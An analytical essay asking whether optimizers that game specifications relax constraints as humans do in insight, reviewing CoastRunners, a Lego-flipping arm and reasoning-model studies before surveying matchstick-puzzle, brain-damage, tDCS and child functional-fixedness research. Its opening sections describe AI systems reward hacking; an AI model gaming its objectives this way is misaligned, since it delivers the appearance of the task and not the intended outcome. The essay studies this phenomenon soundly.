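# Do Blind Optimizers Relax Constraints, or Did They Never Hold Them?

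## Specification gaming and the comparison with human insight

Specification gaming is behaviour in which a computer program scores well on a task as written but fails to do what its designers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case, in which researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for finishing. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and trained the program to raise its score. The boat settled in an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored, on average, 20 percent more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire,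 crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

Observers often describe specification gaming in words they would use for a clever person. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, call it ingenuity. The security technologist Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, predicts that an AI will think "out of the box". These words come naturally because a person who did what the boat did would first have had to set aside the idea that the point of a race is to finish it.

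Psychologists call getting past an idea in this way insight, which means solving a problem by changing how one represents it. It typically follows an impasse, when the solver has run out of ideas under the current representation. One way out is constraint relaxation, in which the solver drops a self-imposed limit that was never part of the problem, as people do in laboratory matchstick puzzles. A learning program may never have contained the idea that the point of a race is to finish it, in which case it had no such limit to drop, even though the lagoon looks like the product of constraint relaxation.

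### How the programs search

Most of the famous cases of specification gaming come from two families of optimizer. An optimizer generates candidate solutions, scores them and shifts toward those that score well. Both families are roughly blind search, in that they generate variations with no information about which will succeed or what the designer intended.

An evolutionary algorithm imitates breeding. The designer chooses an encoding, the format in which the computer represents a candidate. For a walking robot, this might be a list of numbers that control the joints. The program starts with a population of these lists, often random, and tests each one. A fitness function scores each candidate, for instance by the distance the robot walked before it fell over. The program keeps the high scorers as parents, copies their lists, and changes some of the entries at random. Many versions also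 combine parts of two parents. The program tests the offspring in the same way and repeats the cycle for many generations. Because the changes are random, the process gets its direction only from selection, which lets lists that produce longer walks leave more copies.

Reinforcement learning trains a single learner, called an agent, that acts in an environment. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. After a series of actions, an update adjusts the policy. In one common family of methods, the update raises the probability of actions that preceded more reward than usual and lowers the probability of actions that preceded less. Because an early action can lead to reward much later, the method is designed to increase the sum of rewards over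 time.

For the boat, the actions were the game's controls and the reward was the game's points. OpenAI's account describes only the finished behaviour, but the general method suggests how training could have produced it. An untrained policy steers more or less at random. Sometimes it crosses the lagoon and hits a target, and the update makes the turns that led there slightly more likely, so later runs hit the targets more often. A boat that happens to come round just as the targets reappear collects more points than one that comes round early, so training reinforces that timing. None of this requires the program to contain, or to give up, a rule that a boat should finish the race.

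### What counts as specification gaming

Researchers usually follow Krakovna and her colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind in defining specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call it reward hacking. A particular solution that games the specification is an exploit.

Their main example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Flipping the block upside down raises that face and is easier than lifting and placing the block, so the trained arm flipped it. The score was wrong here in the sense that it rewarded something other than stacking.

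Krakovna and colleagues also count the training environment as part of the "specification", and some exploits rely on a flaw in the environment even though the score is reasonable. They mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which it could do because of a fault in the simulated physics. The score was reasonable in that case because distance travelled is a fair measure of walking if the physics is right.

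In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort their cases by whether the flaw is in the score or the environment, because the repairs differ. The designer fixes a flawed score by changing what earns reward, and fixes a gap in the environment by removing a bug or enforcing a limit that had been implicit. They concede that the line is fuzzy, because the score and the environment jointly define the task. For example, they classify CoastRunners as a flaw in the score, yet they think that under the same scoring rule the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon.

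Flawed scores and leaky environments usually both stem from a designer's assumption, meaning a limit on acceptable solutions that the designer takes for granted and does not build into the task. Nobody need have put the assumption into words. Krakovna and colleagues think that such assumptions are more often details that never occurred to the designer.

The search process does not distinguish exploits from other solutions. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that startled expert players in 2016 and helped win the game. Both were unexpected ways to score well. Move 37 pleased the designers because the score in Go is winning, which was what they wanted. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective test that separates the two kinds of surprise. They add that the flipped block is even a good sign for someone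 who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm is powerful.

### Where the stories come from

Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and two collections hold a large share of it. The older, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, circulated from 2018 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its organizers noticed that researchers who worked with evolutionary algorithms kept telling each other about runs that had gone wrong in interesting ways, but almost none of these stories reached print because papers report the experiment that finally worked. They put out a call on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, with the contributors as co-authors. Some anecdotes concern badly chosen fitness functions or bugs that evolution exposed. Others describe legitimate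 solutions that were better than anyone had expected, or parallels with living organisms. The collection was meant both to preserve the record and to warn practitioners. It advises them to look for loopholes as an adversary would and to watch what their simulated creatures actually do.

Dharna and colleagues present their collection as a sequel that extends to the rest of machine learning. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, including 16 newly documented ones told by the scientists involved. The anecdotes range from board games and robot simulators to language models and automated science. The collection mostly leaves out tests that researchers stage to see whether a model will misbehave, because it focuses on surprises that turned up while people were trying to do something else.

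These collections are good evidence that exploits happen in many kinds of system and to careful people. They are weaker evidence of how often exploits happen, because the 2020 collection is a selection of "greatest hits" and nobody counted the uneventful runs. They are also hard to use for a comparison with human insight, because stories were included for being surprising, and Lehman and colleagues define surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. A researcher's surprise is good evidence that the researcher held an assumption, but it is no evidence about whether the program held it too.

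The word "creativity" raises the same problem. Lehman and colleagues use a standard definition of creativity, which requires something original and effective. The definition concerns only the product, so an evolved solution can meet it however it was produced. They also say that evolution lacks the foresight and intention of human creativity. So one can agree that an exploit is creative in their sense without taking a view on whether anything like insight produced it.

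### The insight model as an argument

The insight model is the claim that an optimizer's exploit has the same explanation as human constraint relaxation. People tend to imply it by their choice of words more than they defend it. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. An unstated assumption rules out some solutions.
2. A solver who shares the assumption does not consider those solutions.
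3. The optimizer found one of them.
4. So the optimizer shed the assumption.

The premise that unstated assumptions rule things out is hard to dispute. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Any expert would have rejected this design, but none had thought to add a requirement that excluded it.

The premise about solvers who share the assumption is a claim about psychology. *Missing the weird alternative*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons to believe it. First, people search for plans they would actually like, so someone with a stuck jar never thinks of dynamite in the first place. Second, people do not search regions that violate their usual generalizations about what solves problems, unless they make an explicit effort. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and raises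 an objection to it. Chess players look for moves that they hope their opponent will not find, so people cannot be limited to options they like. The essay replies that taking another's perspective may be a separate mental step, which people can fail to carry out. That seems plausible, but controlled experiments on human solvers are a much better test of the premise than an essay's examples.

Even if both premises are true and the optimizer did find an excluded solution, it does not follow that the optimizer relaxed an assumption. If holding the assumption keeps the solution out of consideration, then the optimizer did not hold the assumption when it found the solution. But relaxing an assumption also requires having held it earlier, and none of these three claims shows that the optimizer did, so it may never have held the assumption at all.

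The case for the model is weaker still if the second premise means only that sharing the assumption makes the excluded solutions unlikely to come up. A search that tries millions of candidates might then find one while the assumption is still in force, so the discovery would not even establish that the assumption was absent at t₁.

We can usually take for granted that human solvers once held the assumption they drop. In its post, OpenAI expects that the vast majority of people would try to complete the racecourse, so a person circling in the lagoon has very probably set aside the assumption that they should finish. An observer who imagines sitting in the boat makes the same assumption and then credits the program with overcoming it. The comparison with human insight depends on whether the optimizer ever held that assumption.

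### The reply that there was nothing to shed

Dharna and colleagues answer that the boat had no constraint to relax. They write that designers expect a model to approach a task roughly as a human would, and so leave limits implicit. Human players respect those limits out of common sense, physical intuition or familiarity with the kind of task, but an AI agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". On this view, the boat was free to use the lagoon from the start, because the limit existed only in the minds of the people at OpenAI.

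Schneier reaches the same conclusion, writing that an AI will think outside the box "simply because it won't have a conception of the box". He compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. A person could not write that software without understanding that it was cheating, but an optimizer told to maximize performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design without that understanding. Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the hacker mindset as ignoring a system's surface abstractions and treating it as a stock of parts. Human hackers are like the engineers in this respect, because they have usually noticed those abstractions before they ignore them.

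The fixes that OpenAI proposed for the boat fit this reply. The program could learn from human demonstrations, receive human feedback on its runs, or train on many similar games until it picked up a "common sense" idea of what a race is for. Each fix supplies the assumption from outside, as one would for a program that lacked it. This is only suggestive, since the same fixes might also help a program that once had the assumption and lost it.

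Even people who give this reply do not consistently use its vocabulary. The abstract of *AI Finds A Way* says AI systems can "circumvent human-imposed design limitations", which implies that those limitations were in their way. Lehman and colleagues write of evolution's "creative freedom from human preconceptions", which could mean either that evolution escaped those preconceptions or that it never had them. Probably neither group meant to take a side, but readers pick up the insight model from sentences like these.

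The reply is also stated too broadly. It is most convincing for a program that starts from random settings and receives only a score. "What is actually implemented" can also include an encoding that cannot express some solutions, or a policy that began by imitating human players. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including rules and norms, and they game specifications too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the paper's eight settings. A system trained on human writing may well represent the rule it breaks, so the claim that it never had the assumption needs evidence just as much as the claim that it shed the assumption.

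## How people relax a constraint they imposed on themselves

People overlook solutions that their own assumptions exclude, and some of the clearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments with matchstick puzzles. Psychologists designed these puzzles to test representational change theory, which Stellan Ohlsson began to develop in the 1980s. The theory tries to explain why people get stuck on problems they have all the knowledge to solve, and why they then get unstuck, often with no new information.

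### From past experience to impasse and out again

*Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) describes how people come to relax a constraint they imposed on themselves. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem interprets it in light of similar past problems. This activates useful knowledge, but also constraints, which are pieces of knowledge about what does and does not count as a solution. For example, a person who wants to open a locked door normally assumes that the door should survive. The active constraints limit the options the person considers. If none of those options solves the problem, the person tries them, fails, and reaches an impasse. Persistent failure then relaxes some constraint, which adds options, so a person who was looking for a key may start looking for an axe. If the larger set of options contains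 a short and simple solution, the person finishes quickly.

A person can relax a constraint without deciding to. Knoblich and colleagues explicitly do not claim that relaxation is deliberate or voluntary, and call it "one of the mind's responses to persistent failure". Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2006), in *Heuristics and representational change in two-move matchstick arithmetic tasks*, describe it as an unconscious process. A computer program's lack of intentions or awareness therefore doesn't rule out that it relaxes constraints, since the theory of human insight requires neither. The theory does require that a constraint was active, kept the solution out of consideration, and later stopped doing so.

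The theory would explain little if psychologists could identify the constraints only after seeing which puzzles people failed, so Knoblich and colleagues add a rule for predicting which constraints people relax first. A constraint has wide scope if relaxing it would change a large part of how the person represents the problem. They picture the representation as a tree, like a grammatical diagram of a sentence, in which constraints near the top have wider scope than those near the bottom. Narrow constraints should be easier to relax because relaxing them changes less of the representation.

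People can also get stuck when no rule about solutions is blocking them. They see familiar patterns as single units, or chunks, and some problems require them to take a chunk apart, which Knoblich and colleagues call chunk decomposition. The Roman numeral VII is a loose chunk because V and I have meanings of their own, while X is a tight chunk because its two slanted strokes don't. Tight chunks should be harder to break up. Someone may fail to consider moving one stroke of an X because they don't see the strokes as separate, not because they have ruled the move out.

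### Matchstick arithmetic

In matchstick arithmetic, the solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals built from sticks, and has to make it true by moving a single stick without discarding it. Nobody who kept to the ordinary rules of arithmetic could do this. Knoblich and colleagues identify three constraints that people bring with them from school:

- The value constraint is that a number cannot change without a compensating change elsewhere, as when one adds the same amount to both sides.
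- The operator constraint is that nobody may arbitrarily change a plus, minus or equals sign.
- The tautology constraint is that an equation should state a calculation, so that writing X = X is pointless.

The constraints' scope widens in that order, because the value constraint applies to single numerals, the operator constraint to terms such as II + II, and the tautology constraint to the whole equation. The table shows one puzzle of each type that Knoblich and colleagues used, with the median time people took on that type in the first experiment.

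| Type | False equation | Solution | What has to give way | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Value constraint | 40 s | 33 s |
| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | Value and operator constraints | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | Operator and tautology constraints | 300 s | 10 s |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Value constraint and a tight chunk | 140 s | 42 s |

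In Type A, the solver moves a stick from VII to VI. In Type B, the solver moves the upright stick of the plus sign to the neighbouring II, which turns the II into III and leaves a minus sign. In Type C, the solver lays the upright stick of the plus sign flat to make a second equals sign, so the result is true but involves no calculation. In Type D, the solver slides one stroke of the X to turn it into a V and leaves the signs unchanged. Every solution takes one trivial movement, so differences in solving time come almost entirely from how long people take to think of it.

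Twenty students in Hamburg who already knew Roman numerals took part in this first experiment. They worked through two blocks of six puzzles, with five minutes for each puzzle, and the second block contained new puzzles of the same types. Knoblich and colleagues recorded 300 seconds for anyone who ran out of time, so the median of 300 for Type C means at least half of the students failed. In the second block, the types did not differ reliably.

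The experimenters told the solution to anyone who had not found it. Many students therefore already knew that tautologies were allowed when they reached the second tautology puzzle. That drop is good evidence that they had been held back more by assuming tautologies were not allowed than by a lack of skill. It is weaker evidence that repeated failure alone relaxes a constraint, which is how the theory explains people escaping without help.

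The order of difficulty was the same in two further experiments. Among 38 people in Munich, who were given different puzzles, the median times for Types A, B and C were 43, 126 and 300 seconds. Among 78 students in Chicago, who were less used to Roman numerals, they were 61, 95 and 300 seconds. In both groups, Types A and B differed reliably in time but not in the share of people who solved them, probably because most people solved both.

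### Whether the change carries over

The Chicago experiment also tested whether people were just remembering particular puzzles. In the second block, some students got the same puzzles again, while others got puzzles with new numerals, a new order, or both. The share of puzzles solved rose from 66 to 96 percent overall, and similarity to the earlier puzzles made no detectable difference to that share. Memory did make students somewhat faster. The median time for tautology puzzles fell from 300 seconds to 6 when the puzzle was identical, and to 19 when both the numerals and their order were new.

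Everyone in Chicago had practised on every type, so a further experiment with 34 students tried to remove one obstacle but not another. Some of the students began with equations that already had two equals signs, such as VI = III = III, which becomes true when one of the signs is changed to a plus. Students learn no rule in school against turning a strange equation into a normal one, and everyone in this group solved the puzzle. Only 61 percent of the students who began with the ordinary tautology puzzle solved it. Breaking up an X was about equally hard in both formats, with 69 percent of students succeeding in the strange format and 61 percent in the ordinary one.

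The students who had started with equations containing two equals signs later took a median of 11 seconds to solve the ordinary tautology puzzle, compared with 175 seconds for those who saw it first. They had already learned from those equations that the form was acceptable. This is the best evidence in the paper that a specific assumption, rather than general unfamiliarity with matchsticks, made those puzzles hard.

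### Where solvers look

The same research group later recorded people's eye movements, which show how people work on a puzzle before they announce an answer. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (Graf, Danek and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the results for puzzles that require relaxing a constraint. At first, everybody looked mainly at the numerals. In the final third of the period, people who later solved the puzzle looked more at the operators, while those who failed kept looking at the numerals. Solvers and non-solvers therefore seem to have started with the same restricted view of what could change, and only the solvers widened it.

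A third of a five-minute attempt is a long time, so these data cannot show whether the shift was sudden. Bilalić and colleagues (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, found that attention to the crucial elements often grew gradually before the solution, and that the earlier it began to grow, the less sudden the solution felt. Graf and colleagues applied a statistical method that searches for break points to another set of data, from 61 people working on a tautology puzzle. They found that solvers' attention to the plus sign jumped around 90 percent of the way through the attempt, and they point out that ordinary methods of analysis can make a sudden change look gradual. Whether a solution felt sudden is therefore a poor test of whether someone has relaxed a constraint.

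Only 34 percent of those 61 people solved the puzzle in five minutes. The rest received the hint "You can change the operators, too." Their attention to the equals sign doubled immediately, and their attention to the plus sign doubled soon afterwards, but only a further 11 percent found the answer. One plausible reason is that the hint addressed the operator constraint but not the tautology constraint. Nobody continued without a hint, so it is unclear how many of the late solvers needed it.

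### A rule or a habit

Knoblich and colleagues concede that they have no independent evidence that people store their knowledge of arithmetic as constraints. Solution times alone can't distinguish a rule that forbids a move from a habit that makes it unlikely. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Set on Insight Problem Solving*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich describe how a habit could produce similar behaviour. The solver has many procedures available, and the ones an insight puzzle needs are at first very unlikely to be selected. Repeated failure makes the usual procedures less likely, until the solver tries an unusual one. This description includes no rule about acceptable solutions, and it closely resembles the way reinforcement learning makes unsuccessful actions less probable.

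Some psychologists have proposed that people reach insights by producing more or less random variants and keeping what works. Knoblich and colleagues accept this as a general description of problem solving, and think their students probably did keep trying moves until one worked. But they object that it doesn't explain why some moves take so much longer to come to mind, or why a single encounter removes most of the difference. Explaining this requires an added assumption about which moves people try first, and in matchstick arithmetic such an assumption would play much the same role as the constraints. Showing that a solver works by trial and error therefore doesn't settle whether it has constraints.

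Trial and error with one's hands does not seem to be enough to relax a constraint. In *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra*, Spiridonov, Erofeeva and colleagues (2026) told people to use physical or virtual sticks, but did not reproduce the benefit that earlier researchers had reported. Moving the sticks did not help people break up chunks, and it interfered with relaxing the wider constraints. However, participants made few movements, averaging under three before the final one on the tautology puzzle. People who are stuck may also move the sticks more, so the movement may be partly a result of the difficulty.

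### The nine-dot problem has more than one obstacle

The history of the nine-dot problem shows how easy it is to overestimate how much a single constraint explains. The solver has to join nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The solution extends lines past the edge of the square, and the traditional explanation of the difficulty is that people assume they must stay inside it.

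A person can relax the assumption about the square and still fail, which would be unlikely if that assumption were the only difficulty. Kershaw and Ohlsson, in *Training for Insight*, report that fewer than 5 percent of undergraduates solve the problem within a few minutes. They propose three separate difficulties: the solver has to turn at a point where there is no dot, draw lines that cross, and pick up interior dots on the way. Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne, in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, argue more generally that perceptual habits, prior knowledge and the demands of the process interact. Ohlsson helped develop the constraint theory and co-wrote both papers, which refine it.

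Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) found support for this in *When insight just won't come*. They gave people visual hints about the shape of the solution, and still almost nobody solved the problem.

### Progress as an alternative to relaxation

Ormerod and MacGregor (2020), in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, argue that constraint relaxation is not needed to explain how people escape from an impasse. They defend a theory, developed with Chronicle, that solvers pick moves that seem to bring them closer to the goal and look for new kinds of move only when none of the available ones makes enough progress.

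In the nine-dot problem, a line makes enough progress if it picks up as many dots as the ratio of remaining dots to remaining lines. Suppose someone draws around the edge of the square. The first line collects three dots, when nine dots and four lines require only 2.25. The second and third lines each collect two more, which is just enough for six dots and three lines, then four dots and two lines. The last line falls short because it reaches only one of the two remaining dots. The person gets no warning until the end, and can then try many similar routes that look just as promising. On this account, people can stay inside the square for a long time without assuming that they have to.

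Ormerod and MacGregor measure progress on a matchstick puzzle by how much a move reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation. They gave 133 people one puzzle each. In the standard tautology puzzle, 12 percent solved the version with small numbers and 62 percent solved the version with large numbers. In the large-number version, the numeral LI (51) clearly caused most of the mismatch, and changing it was part of the solution. When the puzzle started as a tautology, the size of the numbers made little difference, with 72 percent solving the small-number version and 77 percent the large-number one.

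Ormerod and MacGregor accept that knowledge of arithmetic makes these puzzles hard. They doubt that failure switches that knowledge off, since something would then have to switch it back on before the person could do ordinary arithmetic again. In their view, people who are stuck look for something better and notice a cue that happens to lead to the solution.

The experiment is a serious problem for the view that scope alone determines difficulty, because both versions had a tautology as their answer. It is a smaller problem for the idea of relaxation, because someone who offers a tautology as the answer no longer rules out tautologies, whatever drew their attention to it. Ormerod and MacGregor may well be right about what guides the search but wrong that nothing was relaxed.

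Öllinger and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite. They gave 120 people puzzles that required two moves, and varied whether one of the moves brought the two sides closer together or further apart. This made little difference, but it mattered a lot which constraint people had to relax. The size of the cue may explain the disagreement. In one of their examples, the helpful move turns "9 = 1" into "9 = 3", which is much less conspicuous than a 51 among small differences.

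There is some agreement behind these results. Ormerod, MacGregor and Chronicle (2002), in *Dynamics and Constraints in Insight Problem Solving*, wrote that a full account needs both inappropriate constraints and something that steers people towards them. Öllinger and colleagues likewise doubt that setting the theories against each other helps, since neither explains the whole process.

### Misunderstanding the task

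Macchi, Inglese and Caravona (2026), in *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?*, argue that insight problems are hard because the solver misunderstands what the experimenter meant, and that the solver succeeds by reinterpreting it. Their example is a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked only for the ball's price, people tend to answer ten cents, although the right answer is five. In earlier work that Macchi and colleagues describe, asking for both prices raised correct answers from 10 to 90 percent. The original wording had suggested that the bat's price was known.

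Macchi and colleagues tested the idea on the matchstick puzzle I = II + II. Within three minutes, 14 of the 30 people who saw a stylized drawing solved it, compared with 23 of the 29 who saw a photograph of real matchsticks, in which one stick of the plus sign visibly lay across the other. They conclude that the photograph cleared up a misunderstanding about whether the operator could change. But it may equally have aided chunk decomposition, by helping people see the plus sign as two sticks.

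Six people who saw the drawing gamed the specification by using their one move to turn the equals sign into ≠. The resulting statement, that one does not equal two plus two, is true, and the instructions required only that people move a single stick, discard nothing and make the problem arithmetically correct. The experimenters marked the answer wrong because it was too generic. They had evidently assumed that the result would be an equation. If the six count as solvers, the score for the drawing rises to 20 out of 30, and the photograph's advantage shrinks from about 33 percentage points to 13. These six had altered an operator, so the operator constraint did not keep them from the intended answer.

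### Four signatures of relaxation

A solver who relaxes a constraint should behave differently from one who never had it. The research on insight suggests four signs to look for:

1. An impasse comes before the solution. The solver stops producing ideas or keeps repeating attempts that have already failed. Slowness is not enough, because a solver can also be slow while making steady progress through a long list of options.
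2. Difficulty increases with the scope of the constraint. Researchers have to rank the constraints before they see the results, since they could fit a ranking to almost any results afterwards. They also have to control for other cues, such as a conspicuous 51.
3. The change transfers to problems that share the constraint, even if they look different. It should do much less for equally hard problems that do not share it. The effect need not always be helpful, as Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich found in their work on mental set, where practice on one kind of insight problem could help or hinder people on another.
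4. Hints aimed at the constraint help more than equally informative hints about something else. A hint can still fail when the diagnosis is right. Ormerod, MacGregor and Chronicle found that people tended to miss visual hints about the correct first move when other moves seemed to offer progress, so a solver who ignores a hint may still have the constraint.

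## Solvers who lack the constraint to begin with

Some people and animals may solve an insight puzzle without having any constraint to relax. In several experiments, people with brain damage, young children and monkeys found solutions that most healthy adults or older children missed, even though they did worse on other parts of the task.

Such a solver might lack the constraint altogether and have the answer available from the start. The constraint might be present but weak, so that the answer comes to mind sooner than usual. Or the solver might start out as restricted as anyone else and drop the constraint earlier. Under representational change theory, only a solver who drops a constraint has had an insight, but the answer would look the same in all three cases.

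### Frontal lobe damage

Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues (2005), in *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex*, predicted that damage to the lateral frontal cortex would help people with the hardest matchstick puzzles. The prediction combines two theories. The neuroscientist Chris Frith had proposed that the prefrontal cortex, especially its upper outer part, "sculpts the response space", meaning that when a task is not routine, this region defines a set of suitable responses and biases the person towards them. According to the theory of constraint relaxation, healthy people fail the tautology puzzle because this set leaves out the answer. If damage prevents the brain from narrowing the options, the answer should remain among them.

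The experiment compared 23 healthy people with 35 patients who each had a single area of damage, located by a brain scan. Seventeen patients had damage to the lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side of the brain. The other 18 had damage to the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface between the hemispheres, where neither of the two theories predicted that damage would help. Among the patients with lateral damage, 82 percent solved the tautology puzzles (Type C), compared with 43 percent of the healthy group.

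To check whether the patients differed in some other way, such as how hard they tried, Reverberi and colleagues scored each person's first success on each type of puzzle separately from later attempts at the same type. Once someone has solved one tautology puzzle, later ones mostly test other abilities, such as reading the numerals and keeping track of moves, so a deficit in those abilities should show up in the later attempts.

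Healthy people outperformed the patients on Type B puzzles, in which a stick moves from the plus sign to a numeral. These puzzles have about ten possible moves on average, nearly twice as many as Types A and C, so the solver has to remember more failed attempts. The patients were therefore not better solvers in general, and greater effort is unlikely to explain their success with tautologies.

The groups were small, with 14 of 17 patients and 10 of 23 healthy people succeeding. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it would have been just above the usual threshold of 0.05 if one fewer patient had succeeded.

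It is also unclear whether the patients lacked the constraint from the start or abandoned it while working. They had presumably learned the usual arithmetic at school, so they probably knew that equations normally state a calculation. Frith's theory implies that this knowledge no longer narrowed their options. But they had three minutes for each puzzle, plus another minute with a hint, which is long enough to start with the constraint and then abandon it. Eye movements could help distinguish these possibilities, because someone without the constraint should look at the operators from the beginning.

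### Electrical stimulation of healthy brains

Researchers have tried to produce a similar effect temporarily in healthy people using transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. They generally expect the cortex to become less excitable under the negative electrode (cathodal stimulation) and more excitable under the positive one (anodal stimulation). In sham stimulation, which serves as a placebo, the current stops soon after it starts.

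In *Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2017), Luft, Zioga and colleagues targeted part of the region in Frith's theory. Sixty people attempted 12 matchstick puzzles, received 15 minutes of cathodal, anodal or sham stimulation, and then attempted 12 new puzzles and any they had failed. They had two minutes for each puzzle before the computer gave a hint. After cathodal stimulation, 32 percent solved a tautology puzzle, compared with 5 percent in each of the other groups.

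Those percentages represent six people after cathodal stimulation and one in each of the other groups. Luft and colleagues report a significant difference between cathodal and sham stimulation (p = 0.036) using a chi-square test, which is unreliable for such small counts. A two-tailed Fisher's exact test, which is designed for them, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The cathodal group also became less consistent at solving Type B puzzles, which fits the pattern in the patients. But this group had been unusually consistent before stimulation, so it may have returned to normal.

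Luft and colleagues excluded four people who had solved a tautology puzzle before the stimulation, because later tautology puzzles would have been too easy for them. This was reasonable, but it removed the people most likely to have had a weak constraint or none. The result therefore applies mainly to people who started with the constraint.

An earlier study, *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* (Chi and Snyder, 2011), first accustomed 60 participants to one kind of solution by giving them 27 puzzles that all required turning an X into a V. They then received stimulation of the anterior temporal lobes, near the temples, for five minutes before two test puzzles and throughout them. The harder test puzzle required turning a plus sign into an equals sign. Within six minutes, 60 percent solved it with cathodal stimulation on the left and anodal on the right, compared with 20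 percent under sham stimulation (p = 0.022). On the easier puzzle, 85 and 45 percent succeeded. Reversing the current gave no reliable benefit on either puzzle.

All the groups struggled in the first minute of the harder puzzle, although the current had already been on for five minutes. After two and a half minutes, only the group with the helpful stimulation still had new solvers. If the stimulation had removed the constraint in advance, we would expect more early solutions. The pattern looks more like people started out stuck and were more likely to get free, though a weakened constraint could also produce it. Chi and Snyder list several possible mechanisms, including less reliance on expectations and a better ability to switch approaches.

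These effects have not replicated well. Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, gave 63 people both real and sham stimulation, at least a week apart, and found no significant benefit on matchstick or word puzzles. They call the matchstick result inconclusive because the experiment had too little statistical power. One of the two test puzzles in each session was so hard that only three people solved it, and the puzzles used ordinary numerals and did not have tautologies as answers. Salvi, Beeman and colleagues (2020), in *TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving*, found a benefit from stimulating the right side, but tested only word puzzles.

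The wider literature gives little support to Luft and colleagues' result. Horvath (2015), in *Quantitative review finds no evidence of cognitive effects*, ran 59 pooled analyses and found no reliable effect of this kind of stimulation on cognition in healthy adults. *A meta-analysis of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* (2024) combined 32 studies of creative thinking and found a small benefit from anodal stimulation but none from cathodal. Anodal stimulation helped over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region Luft and colleagues targeted, which is the opposite of their result. An average over many creative tasks could hide a benefit limited to one kind of puzzle, since the same stimulation may help with one task and hinder another. Even so, the patients' results are better evidence than the stimulation experiments that reducing frontal control can help with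 tautologies.

### Young children and the uses of a box

People often fail to use an object in an unusual way after seeing its normal use, which psychologists call functional fixedness. In the classic demonstration, adults have to attach a candle to a wall and are slow to use a box of tacks as a shelf. They do better when the box is empty, because they don't see it being used as a container.

German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, adapted this for 60 children aged five to seven. A toy bear wanted something from a high shelf, and the children could help by turning a box upside down and building a tower of bricks on top. The bricks and other objects started inside the box for half of the children and beside it for the other half.

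In *Acquiring an understanding of design* (2003), Defeyter and German later used unfamiliar tools to test whether the younger children simply knew less about boxes. Each of 120 children had to push a toy out of a tube with a stick. Half first saw the experimenter use that stick to switch on lights or make music. The table shows the average time children took to use the box, excluding those who never used it, and the share of children who chose the right stick first.

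| Age | Box: objects inside | Box: objects beside it | Stick: use shown | Stick: use not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 s | 56 s | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 114 s | 51 s | 35% | 95% |
| 7 | 115 s | 29 s | 40% | 80% |

Seeing the box hold things greatly hindered the six- and seven-year-olds but made no reliable difference to the five-year-olds. The first experiment had only ten children in each cell, but the same researchers replicated the result twice with 100 children in total. About 65 percent of the five-year-olds used the box whether or not they had seen it hold things. Among the seven-year-olds, seeing this cut the share from 89 to 18 percent.

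German and Defeyter considered whether younger children might be better at changing their view of a problem. They thought this very unlikely, because that ability is thought to depend on managing one's own thinking, which develops in the early school years. The five-year-olds' solution times also count against it, since seeing the box in use should have slowed them down if they had first ruled it out and then reconsidered.

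The younger children knew what the tools were normally for, but this did not limit what they considered. In the stick experiment, every child who had seen the demonstration could say what the sticks did, and the younger children's answers were as good as the older ones'. Defeyter and German think that five-year-olds count any goal a user has as an object's function, whereas older children tie the function to what the object was made for. *How children come to (not) detect and apply multiple functions for objects* (2024) offers another explanation, tracing difficulties with multiple functions to two representations that children build by handling objects, one centred on actions and the other on purposes.

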